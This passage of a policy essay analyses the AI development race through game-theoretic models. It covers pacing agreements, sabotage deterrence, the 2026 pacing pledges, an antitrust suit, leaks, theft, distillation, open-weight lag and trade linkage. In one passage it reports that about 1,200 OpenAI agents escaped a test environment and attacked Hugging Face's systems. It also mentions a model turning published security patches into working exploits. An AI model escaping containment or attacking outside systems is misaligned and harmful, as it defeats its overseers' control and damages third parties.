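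Inspectors can also wrongly accuse a firm that has kept the agreement. Suppose that in Fudenberg and Koh's model, at a hazard of 0.75, a false alarm starts a permanent race once per unit of time on average. In a new calculation from the model, the longest lag that allows pacing then falls from 0.27 to 0.19. The agreement is worth less because it may collapse even if no one cheats, so a firm has less to lose by cheating.

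### Sabotage as a deterrent

Rival states could threaten to destroy a cheat's AI project instead of racing against it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a standoff in which any state that tries to seize control through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, by methods ranging from cyberattacks on a training run to strikes on data centres. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

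The payoffs in the first table show when such a threat would work. Suppose A breaks its promise to be careful. B has a 50% chance of noticing, and if it then attacks, it has a 50% chance of destroying A's project, which would leave A with nothing. Cheating is then worth 54 × 0.75 = 40.5 to A, less than the 45 it gets by being careful, so the threat deters A if A believes it.

B would have to want to carry out the threat. If B does nothing about a cheat, it expects 9. If it attacks and succeeds, it has no competitor and expects 90. Attacking is therefore worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 9 = 49.5, less whatever B loses when A retaliates. B will attack only if it expects to lose less than 40.5.

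But B might also attack A when A has kept its promise. Attacking would be worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 45 = 67.5 to B, compared with 45 for leaving A alone, so retaliation has to reduce B's payoff by more than 22.5 to deter it. The arrangement is stable only if the reduction is between 22.5 and 40.5, so that B is deterred from attacking if A keeps its promise but not if A cheats.

The threat is weaker if sabotage is hard to carry out, as the RAND critic mentioned earlier believes. If an attack had only a 10% chance of success, cheating would be worth 51.3 to A, and the threat would not deter it. B would also gain only about 8 by attacking A for cheating, so a small risk of retaliation would deter B from attacking.

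Sabotage also requires judging how close a rival is to dangerous AI, which is difficult even for the rival. A mistaken attack is much harder to undo than a mistaken decision to speed up. Companies cannot lawfully sabotage each other, so they would have to rely on speeding up, going to court or withdrawing trade.

### What the companies promised in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed it to pausing development on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, Semafor reported, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A firm in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model would do the same, because slowing down alone would mostly help its rivals.

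In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press).

That month about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training and slowed its wider development work, according to lawyers at Holland & Knight. It did this without an agreement. A leader that has just seen how dangerous its technology is may slow down to protect itself, as in the third region of the model, although OpenAI also had its reputation to repair.

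Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, gave the Hugging Face attack as one reason to slow down. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. In an earlier essay he had called a substantial slowdown untenable, because authoritarian countries would simply keep going. He now proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
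2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. Amodei said the second step would need government support. He also said pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. He hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety work before AI reached critical levels of capability.

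Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would give evaluators the same access, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote only "Dario is right." Hassabis also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

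### What outsiders could check

Amodei wrote, in a passage quoted by The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, that embedded evaluators can check whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow "at the level of nuts and bolts". They can't check whether a company keeps to a speed limit until it has accepted one. Amodei's description of their job doesn't include telling competitors how capable a company's internal models are, the information that shortens the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

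The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed at the end of September. According to the Associated Press, it covers a board committee at each company, as well as the auditors and internal standards described earlier. None of these limits how fast a company can develop AI, and an auditor could report full compliance even if the rules were weak.

| Who | What they promised | What an outsider could check |
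|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Access for embedded evaluators | Whether it follows its stated safety practices |
| OpenAI | The same access | The same, once the evaluators are at work |
| Musk and Hassabis, in September | General support | Nothing specific |
| Signatories of the White House Accord | Internal controls and external auditors | Whether a company has an auditor and follows its own rules |

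In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following this framework voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time.

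A law would help with the commitment problem, because each company would know that its American rivals faced the same speed limit. But Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump had already rejected a slowdown. By early December 2026, the companies had not announced a joint speed limit.

### The antitrust suit

Four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on 18 September. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, mainly through the public statements of 12 September, and that this makes the subscriptions less valuable. They also cite the employees' statement from July as a sign that coordination began earlier.

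The plaintiffs accept that a company may decide on its own to slow down for safety, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption from competition law. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs object to the "shortcut" of replacing individual accountability with collective restraint. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that private agreements between the most powerful companies themselves endanger safety.

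In the third region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger is great enough for a leader to slow down alone. In the middle region, a company slows down only if it expects its rival to do the same, so banning companies from discussing a slowdown could leave both racing. But the model does not require a contract, because each company can watch its rival and respond. US competition law generally punishes agreements rather than similar behaviour by firms that decide separately, so companies might lawfully publish their own limits and see who follows.

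Holland & Knight's lawyers explain that the outcome of an antitrust case over a pact to slow AI development can depend on which of two legal tests a court applies. Some agreements between competitors, including a bare agreement to restrict output, are illegal whatever their effects. For others, a court weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. A pact to slow AI development could count as a restriction on output, and the lawyers think a safety justification would be unlikely to save it if the court applied the first test.

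The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price. It argued in court that price competition would endanger the public by encouraging poor work, but the US Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978.

Companies can reduce the legal risk by changing what they agree on. Holland & Knight's lawyers contrast an agreement to slow down together with an agreement to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. A court would see the second very differently. Joint research could also make pacing easier, because firms become willing to pace themselves at a lower level of danger when safety research moves faster. Embedded evaluators are also fairly safe legally, since a company can invite them without coordinating with its competitors.

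Limits on computing power, the kinds of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI are riskier. So are shared checkpoints, where a model that shows a dangerous ability must pass agreed tests before its developer continues. An existing law on joint research gives only partial protection.

In his September essay, Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The three-company standards group described earlier will therefore have to take care that its standards do not become an agreement on speed.

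By December, the case had not reached its main question, which was whether the four companies had an agreement. SpaceXAI had tried to separate itself from the other defendants and send the claims against it to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate the company in November (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

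### Is pacing a cartel?

Some critics think the leading companies want to slow down to protect their profits. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings from the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz that government intervention could mainly protect established firms. Others see Amodei's essay as marketing, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when he published it.

A profit motive alone doesn't show whether firms are slowing down for safety or forming a cartel, because they expect to gain either way. At a hazard of 0.75 in the model, pacing makes each firm 10% more valuable than racing does, because a disaster would end its profits.

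A slowdown for safety differs from a cartel in whether the companies would still want to slow down if there were no danger. In the model they would not, because it assumes that a firm gains more from its own progress (α) than it loses from its rival's (β), so both firms earn more when both improve. If β were greater than α, both would want a slowdown even with perfectly safe AI. Regulators could tell the two apart by watching what the companies do when safety work gets ahead. Companies that were slowing down only for safety would speed up again, while a cartel would find reasons to stay slow.

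In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic isn't cautious enough. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead the industry so that its safety practices will spread, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. thezvi replies that Anthropic's example encourages rivals both to race towards superintelligence and to copy safety practices he considers woefully inadequate.

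### Is pacing a gift to China?

If American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, the American lead will shrink. Suppose the lead equals one year of progress at full speed. If the American companies move at half speed while the Chinese ones stay at full speed, the lead lasts two years. If a chip shortage holds the Chinese companies to 70% of full speed, the lead lasts five years.

This is roughly Amodei's answer to the critics. He wants to combine pacing with restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and with better protection against model theft and copying. He argues that the United States could then take the extra year or two without losing its lead. Alberto also thinks Chinese companies are too far behind to take advantage of a slowdown.

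The answer depends on how large the lead is and how well the restrictions work, and governments may disagree about both. It also makes the third step harder. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". A government that believes this has little reason to join an agreement.

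In Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium, the leader lets the laggard catch up before the two pace themselves together. Amodei instead proposes that China cooperate on safety while the United States works to stay ahead. China might accept if it feared a disaster enough, but it would be agreeing to remain behind and would want something in return.

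## Leaks, theft and copying between projects

American companies can slow down without falling behind only while their lead lasts, and a lead shrinks when rivals learn how the leader's AI works. Leaks *about* capability tell rivals how far a project has got, while leaks *of* capability let them do what the project can do. If a newspaper reports that a company's unreleased model can run experiments by itself, rivals may change their plans, but they are no better at building such a model. If an engineer brings them the training code, they can build one sooner.

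### Staff who change jobs

A researcher who joins a rival knows which methods worked and which expensive experiments failed. The new employer can use that knowledge from the first day, even if the researcher brings no files.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, notes that some researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI, while the richest companies poach from everyone else. A junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. High pay is one way to keep secrets. Another is to tell employees only what they need to know, though this slows the company's own research. Most of the leading US developers are based in California, where companies usually can't forbid employees to join a competitor because the state doesn't enforce most such agreements.

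A company can sue if departing employees take documents or code. In September 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that eight employees had taken source code for its Grok chatbot and other confidential information when they left for OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the suit because xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI induced the employees to steal anything, or that they used stolen secrets in their new jobs, according to Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that she dismissed the suit again in June 2026 because xAI had still not shown that OpenAI induced the engineer Xuechen Li to take xAI's secrets.

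Secrets may still have passed in these cases, but the rulings suggest that a lawsuit is a weak defence against a rival's hiring. The company that lost the staff has to show what its rival did, and it can't see what happens inside that rival.

### Theft by an insider

Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's custom AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training AI, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. During the same period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. A document from his own company, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it",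 referring to Google's system.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The Department of Justice called this the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not produced enough evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, as NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports, and said the standard range of zero to six months did not fully reflect how serious the theft was.

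People who cite the Ding case as proof of Chinese state espionage are therefore relying on a verdict that no longer stands. The case is also weak evidence of how much any Chinese project gained, because prosecutors can prove theft without proving that anyone built something with the files. A company that has the plans for a supercomputer still has to obtain the chips and make them work together.

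More than four years passed between Ding's first upload and his sentence. Rivals can catch up with a leading AI model in a small fraction of that time, so Google could not have relied on the courts to protect its lead. A company can protect its secrets better by limiting how many people have access to them and detecting unusual copying as it happens.

### Stolen weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. A thief who takes them gets a finished model without the time or expense of training it. But the weights don't contain instructions for building the next model, so the haul from a single theft loses value as the owner develops better models.

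Leaked weights can also spread far beyond the first thief. In 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA model appeared online about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers. A company can store weights more securely and let fewer people handle them, but it can't take them back once they have spread.

### Distillation

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing anything from the owner's computers. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, and a rival can do it with any model it can pay to use.

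Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models without permission. Anthropic counted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The developers mainly wanted Claude's skill at coding, reasoning and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

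Other US companies have made similar complaints. OpenAI told a congressional committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security, a site on law and national security. Google alleged that a single actor had prompted its Gemini model more than 100,000 times, Fast Company Middle East reports.

These are accusations by competitors. Anthropic says it has high confidence about who was behind each campaign, but it also used its report to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of what a copier gained.

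Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from Claude. About 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model into a smaller one, so MiniMax probably had plenty. If DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude were as long as MiniMax's, they came to only about 1.2 billion tokens. This suggests that DeepSeek gained much less, although a small amount of well-chosen data can help a lot.

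Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation lets a developer match a leading model's general abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Small copies are also less capable than the original. On a difficult science test, R1 answered 71.5% of the questions correctly, while a model distilled from it with 32 billion parameters answered 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion answered 33.8%. Reasoning well across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale training by trial and error, which a developer has to do for itself.

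Outsiders can't easily prove that a model is a copy. Researchers at Graphistry, a security company, suggested that GLM-5.2 from Zhipu (now called Z.ai) might be an illegal distillation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported the claim without confirming it, and Zhipu did not respond.

Anthropic says it has built systems to detect distillation, tightened its checks on new accounts, and begun sharing warning signs with other AI companies. It is also trying to make Claude's outputs less useful for training rivals' models without making them worse for customers. More drastically, a company could reserve its best models for internal use or a few trusted customers, but it would lose revenue, and its rivals would find it harder to tell whether it was keeping an agreement to slow down.

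### Publications and products

When a company publishes a method, every rival gets it on the same day. Even if the company publishes only part of the method, a rival may work out the rest. According to Epoch AI, a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although public information about it was limited. Leaders also gain from publication, because they can use what laggards publish on far more chips.

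A product's release shows what is possible, which can help rivals gain the same capability even if the maker publishes nothing about how the product works. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first of the "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. Several other developers produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less computing power. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners were willing to put in the effort to achieve once one had shown that it was possible.

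A company can delay this by using a new model internally before releasing it. Even after the release, a rival that understood the new method immediately would need time to train a model. Epoch AI uses three months as an example. The leader keeps improving during those months.

### How long a lead lasts

The best public measure of how quickly rivals catch up is the lag between closed models, whose weights stay private, and "open-weight" models, which anyone can download. The leading closed models are mostly American and the leading open-weight ones are mostly Chinese, so the lag is also a rough measure of the gap between the two countries.

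*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses Epoch AI's index of general ability and finds that open models' average lag since January 2026 was similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An evaluation published the same month by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro about twice as far behind. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI later did the same, listing its results in *Open-weight models*.

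| Estimate by | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | about 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |

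The 6 months for GLM-5.2 is the time between its release and that of GPT-5.2, which CAISI judged to be about equally capable.

It isn't clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking ability for most of 2025, so by its measure the lag has shrunk. By Epoch AI's general index, it has grown slightly. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* offers the explanation that the lag moves in cycles. A leading developer jumps ahead with a new kind of model, and the others work out what it did and close the gap until the next jump. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large advances in hacking that it saw in two closed models in April 2026.

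*How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, estimates that public benchmarks understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two compared with private benchmarks, though it acknowledges that its data are imperfect.

None of these figures isolates the effect of leaks, because Chinese developers also make discoveries of their own. The figures also count from a model's release, when the company may already have been using it for months. But they show that a leader can rarely count on keeping a released ability to itself for a year.

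### What a leak does to the race

In the basic model's public race, safety equals the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.6, the risk of disaster is 40%. If a leak of capability halves the gap to 0.3, the risk rises to 70%, because the leader has to drop half of its precautions to stay ahead. At an enmity of 0.5, the same leak raises the risk from zero to 40%.

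The leader may not know about the leak. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.2 and the laggard's is 0.6. The leader picks a safety level of 0.6, which leaves it with a score of 0.6. The laggard then secretly steals enough to raise its capability to 0.9, so it can win with a safety level just under 0.3. The risk is again about 70%, but this time the thief wins. A leader that finds out about a theft can at least protect its position by taking less care.

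Luck weakens the effect but does not remove it. At an enmity of 1 and a decisiveness of 5, halving the gap from 1 to 0.5 still raises the risk from 17% to 47%.

A leak that reveals how capable the projects are can make the race safer or more dangerous. Suppose two projects with an enmity of 1 each know only their own capability, and the leader's is 1.2. The leader picks a safety level of 0.6, for a risk of 40%. If both capabilities then become public and the laggard's is 0.9, the risk rises to 70%. If the laggard's is only 0.2, the leader can be fully safe. With two projects and an enmity of 1, the leak reduces the risk whenever the laggard is less than half as capable as the leader.

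Leaks can also lower enmity. Rendall and colleagues mention the view that espionage could make any advantage from superintelligence short-lived. If so, the loser of the race would soon have much of what the winner had, and losing would matter less. A leak that halves the gap does not raise the risk if the prospect of later leaks also halves enmity. In the first example, the gap would fall to 0.3 and enmity to 0.5, and the risk would stay at 40%.

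The effect of a leak depends on when it happens. A leak before anyone wins narrows the gap between the leader and its rivals. If projects expect the winner's technology to leak afterwards, winning is less valuable to them. The worst case is a race in which secrets leak easily until somebody wins and then stop leaking, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to shut everyone else out.

The copies themselves can also be dangerous. Anthropic argues that a model built by illicit distillation is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If the losing project's AI can cause a disaster too, a leak that spreads capability without safety adds to the risk even if the leader doesn't change its behaviour.

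### Research, trades and agreements

A company has less reason to pay for a discovery that its rivals will soon copy. Suppose a discovery costs 30 and earns 10 a month until rivals have it. If they take four months to copy it, the company makes a profit of 10. If they take two, it loses 10 and would do better to wait for somebody else to make it. Epoch AI says that research costs are the main reason AI companies aren't yet profitable, and a company that copies avoids some of those costs.

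In a dangerous race, less research might be welcome. But the company could instead spend more on secrecy, or rush each discovery to market to earn what it can before rivals catch up. Rushing would leave less time for testing.

Leaks also make it harder to trade technology for restraint. In the opening table of careful and hurried projects, a project gained 9 by hurrying against a careful rival. Suppose the leader offers the laggard a secret worth 20 in return for being careful. The laggard should accept if it has no other way to get the secret. If it thinks it has a 60% chance of getting the secret anyway through a leak, the offer is worth only 0.4 × 20 = 8, which is less than the 9 it would gain by hurrying, so it should refuse. The deal fails once the chance of a leak passes 55%.

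Even negotiating the sale of a secret can leak it. A laggard can't judge what the secret is worth until it has seen it, and by then it has no need to pay. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox. The leader could show what an AI system does without revealing how it works, though a demonstration can be enough to point rivals in the right direction.

A leak can occasionally make a deal possible. In Stafford and Trager's example, a technology deal holds only when the leader is two discoveries ahead. At a gap of three, the leader prefers to race, so a leak that cuts the gap to two makes the deal possible. Another leak of the same size would make the laggard break the deal.

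Leaks about companies' capabilities help sustain agreements to slow AI development. If an employee reveals a secret training run, the company that is cheating has less time to get ahead before its rivals respond. Companies that want such an agreement to last should therefore protect their technology without silencing staff who report a breach. Rivals will still have to judge whether a leak is genuine or a bluff.

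Relying on copying also limits what a laggard can gain from a leader's slowdown. Epoch AI points out that copying a leader's methods or distilling its models mainly helps a developer catch up, and that the developer can go further only by making its own discoveries. If the leader stopped for a year, a laggard that relied on copying would catch up and then have little left to copy.

### Secrecy against openness

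In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom expected openness to do mostly good in the short term. His main worry was the final stage of the race. If rivals are close behind, the leader may have to skip any safety measure that would delay it or make its AI less capable. He also thought openness would make it less likely that a small group would keep AI's benefits for itself. He favoured partial openness, in which a project keeps some of its technology private but lets outsiders help with its safety work and oversee its plans and goals.

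If the leader is four to eight months ahead, based on the measured lags, it has about that long to do extra safety work before its rivals reach its present level.

Later work has challenged the idea that openness about capability makes a race more dangerous. Kreps argues for a more transparent race, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* presents a model in which three labs slowed down when every capability finding was published immediately. This model is compatible with Bostrom's argument because the two concern different degrees of openness. If labs publish or leak only some of their findings, the race becomes closer but there is still a prize for winning it. The industry is much closer to this partial openness than to full publication, since some developers give away their models and others guard theirs.

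Open weights raise a further problem, because a release is permanent. AISI lists benefits of open-weight models: users can run them privately and adapt them, and researchers can do safety work that needs access to the weights. But after the release, the developer can't monitor how people use the model, fix its safeguards in every copy or withdraw it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes GLM-5.2 as only a few months behind the best closed models on capability but far behind on safety. A developer that keeps a model private can still release it later, so when nobody knows how dangerous the model is, the developer has a good reason to wait.

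Waiting also gives others time to prepare. AISI regards the lag in hacking ability as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

### When safety methods leak

Safety methods look like the easiest thing to share. If every project has a new method that halves the delay caused by precautions, the leader can take twice as much care for the same loss of speed. In the race with an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.3, a new calculation from the basic model shows the leader's safety level rising from 0.3 to 0.6 and the risk falling from 70% to 40%. This exactly reverses the increase in risk from the earlier leak of capability.

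The benefit of the leak depends on who already had the method. A leader that had it would have been at 0.6 without the leak. Sharing helps most when someone other than the likely winner has the method, when nobody knows who will win, or when the loser's AI can also cause a disaster.

Sharing a safety method can even do harm if only the leader has it. With an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, the leader can be fully safe. If the laggard gets the method too, it can move faster at any given level of safety and becomes a stronger threat. The leader then has to lower its safety level to 0.8, and the risk rises from zero to 20%. The case for sharing safety methods is still strong in practice, because no project can be sure that it will win, and a careless rival can cause an accident without winning.

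Projects also can't always separate safety from capability. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers began partly as safety research, and it made chatbots far more useful to customers. A lab that published such a method would help its rivals make their models both safer and more capable.

Publishing a fix immediately can also be unsafe. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could use published security fixes for Firefox to produce working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. In that case it would be safer to tell the people who have to install the fix before telling everyone else.

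## How trade, supply and security ties between rivals affect the race

AI developers keep secrets from each other, but they also rent each other's computers and sell models through each other's products. The United States and China trade chips, minerals and soybeans. A project that breaks an agreement about AI may therefore lose something it values from these other dealings, which gives it a reason to comply. This is called linkage. *The Politics of Linkage*, a political science research note, distinguishes mutual linkage from the kinds that one side imposes through coercion or threats.

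### How one dealing can support another

Suppose two countries have agreed to hold back on AI and to keep trade open. A country that cheats on AI gains 3 now and loses 2 later, when the other country starts racing too. Cheating leaves it 1 better off, so the AI agreement fails. A country that cheats on trade gains 1 now and loses 4 later, which leaves it 3 worse off, so the trade agreement holds.

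Now each country announces that it will end both agreements if the other breaks either one. A country that cheats might as well cheat on both, since it will lose both anyway. Cheating on both gains it 4 and loses it 6, so it does better to keep both agreements.

| Agreement | Gain from cheating | Later loss | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 3 | 2 | no |
| Trade alone | 1 | 4 | yes |
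| AI and trade, linked | 4 | 6 | yes |

McGinnis (1986), in *Issue Linkage and the Evolution of International Cooperation*, showed that when two players are in several repeated prisoner's dilemmas at once, linking the games can make cooperation possible in one where it would not otherwise be rational. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, worked out when meeting in several markets helps companies collude.

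Some evidence comes from airlines. *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?* finds that carriers with few routes in common did not cooperate in setting fares, while those with many coordinated almost perfectly. Additional shared routes increased cooperation only among carriers that had few or a moderate number in common. Linked threats may work less well in AI, because companies can't see rivals' unreleased models the way airlines can see rivals' fares.

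### When linking fails

Linking the agreements works in the example because the punishment for cheating in trade is larger than it needs to be to deter that cheating. If a country that cheated in trade also gained 3 and lost 2, cheating on both agreements would gain it 6 and lose it 4, and linking the two would achieve nothing. The threat must also be believable, but a country that ends trade to punish a breach in AI gives up its own gains from trade. A state that cares only about its position relative to its rival may not be deterred, because it loses nothing when trade that benefits both equally ends.

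*Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* finds that linking two issues helps cooperation more when they are substitutes, and can backfire when they are complements. For example, two safeguards against war are substitutes if either is enough to keep the peace. A country can bear to lose one but not both, so a threat to end both is especially frightening.

Chips and AI progress are complements, because a country that races gets more use out of any chips it obtains by breaking the trade terms. A country might then gain 5 instead of 4 by cheating on both agreements. If the loss from ending both were only 4.5 instead of 6, both would fail, even though the trade agreement would have held on its own. In such cases the paper suggests giving the issues to separate, independent agencies.

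Linking trade to AI can also let a trade dispute end an AI agreement. In the first example, suppose there is a 40% chance that trade will collapse over something unrelated and take the AI agreement with it. A country that keeps its promises then has only a 60% chance of enjoying the later benefits, so if it cheats, it loses an average of 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 in later benefits. It cheats because it gains 4 by doing so. It would keep its promises only if the chance of a collapse were below one-third.

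Linking the agreements does more harm if the AI agreement would have held on its own. Suppose a side that cheats on AI loses 5 instead of 2, and trade has a 60% chance of collapsing. If the agreements are separate, both hold, because a side that cheats on AI gains 3 and loses 5, while one that cheats on trade gains 1 and loses an expected 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If they are linked, a side that cheats on both gains 4 and loses an expected 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, so both agreements fail.

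Two rivals in this position could agree to end trade if either breaches the AI agreement, but to keep the AI agreement if they quarrel over trade. This one-way link would not help in the first example, where the AI agreement cannot survive without trade.

When more than two countries negotiate, linking issues can also drive some of them away. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* points out that linkage may bring more countries into an agreement they would otherwise free-ride on, but reduce the number that cooperate on the linked issue. A country that would sign a trade deal might refuse one that also limited its AI companies.

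### Chip exports as leverage

Ties between rivals can give them more to lose from breaking an agreement, but they can also give one side leverage over the other or let secrets leak. Chips give the United States leverage over China because Chinese developers want more advanced chips than they can get elsewhere.

This hold is useful as leverage only if the supply of chips depends on what China does. Suppose racing is worth 3 to China and access to American chips is worth 5:

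| US policy | China's payoff if it holds back | China's payoff if it races |
|---|---|---|
| Sell chips only if China holds back | 5 | 3 |
| Never sell chips | 0 | 3 |
| Always sell chips | 5 | 8 |

China will hold back only if its access to chips depends on its restraint. Amodei's plan to protect the American lead is close to never selling chips to China, and David Sacks's vision of a world that runs on American chips is close to always selling them. Under either approach, the United States would have nothing to offer in return for restraint. Selling chips in return for restraint would carry the main risk of offering any technology as a side payment, which is that the race would be closer if the deal collapsed.

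US policy in November 2026 did not fit the first row of the table either. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* describes a rule, announced on 16 November, that requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in other countries' data centres. The same week, Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. That offer depends on the chips' age, not China's conduct, so it gives China no reason to slow down.

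China also has leverage over the United States, because American industry needs its minerals. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire later in November. China's Commerce Ministry also threatened countermeasures against the latest chip restrictions. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero thinks new Chinese controls on rare earths would wreck the two countries' trade truce.

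As long as each side can hurt the other, both have a reason to avoid a complete break. But a side that cuts off a supply weakens its own leverage, because the buyer will look for another source.

### The US–China dialogue

AI became part of the wider bargaining between China and the US in September 2026. Officials from the two countries discussed it during their economic and trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A few days later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to hold regular talks on AI. The White House called these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

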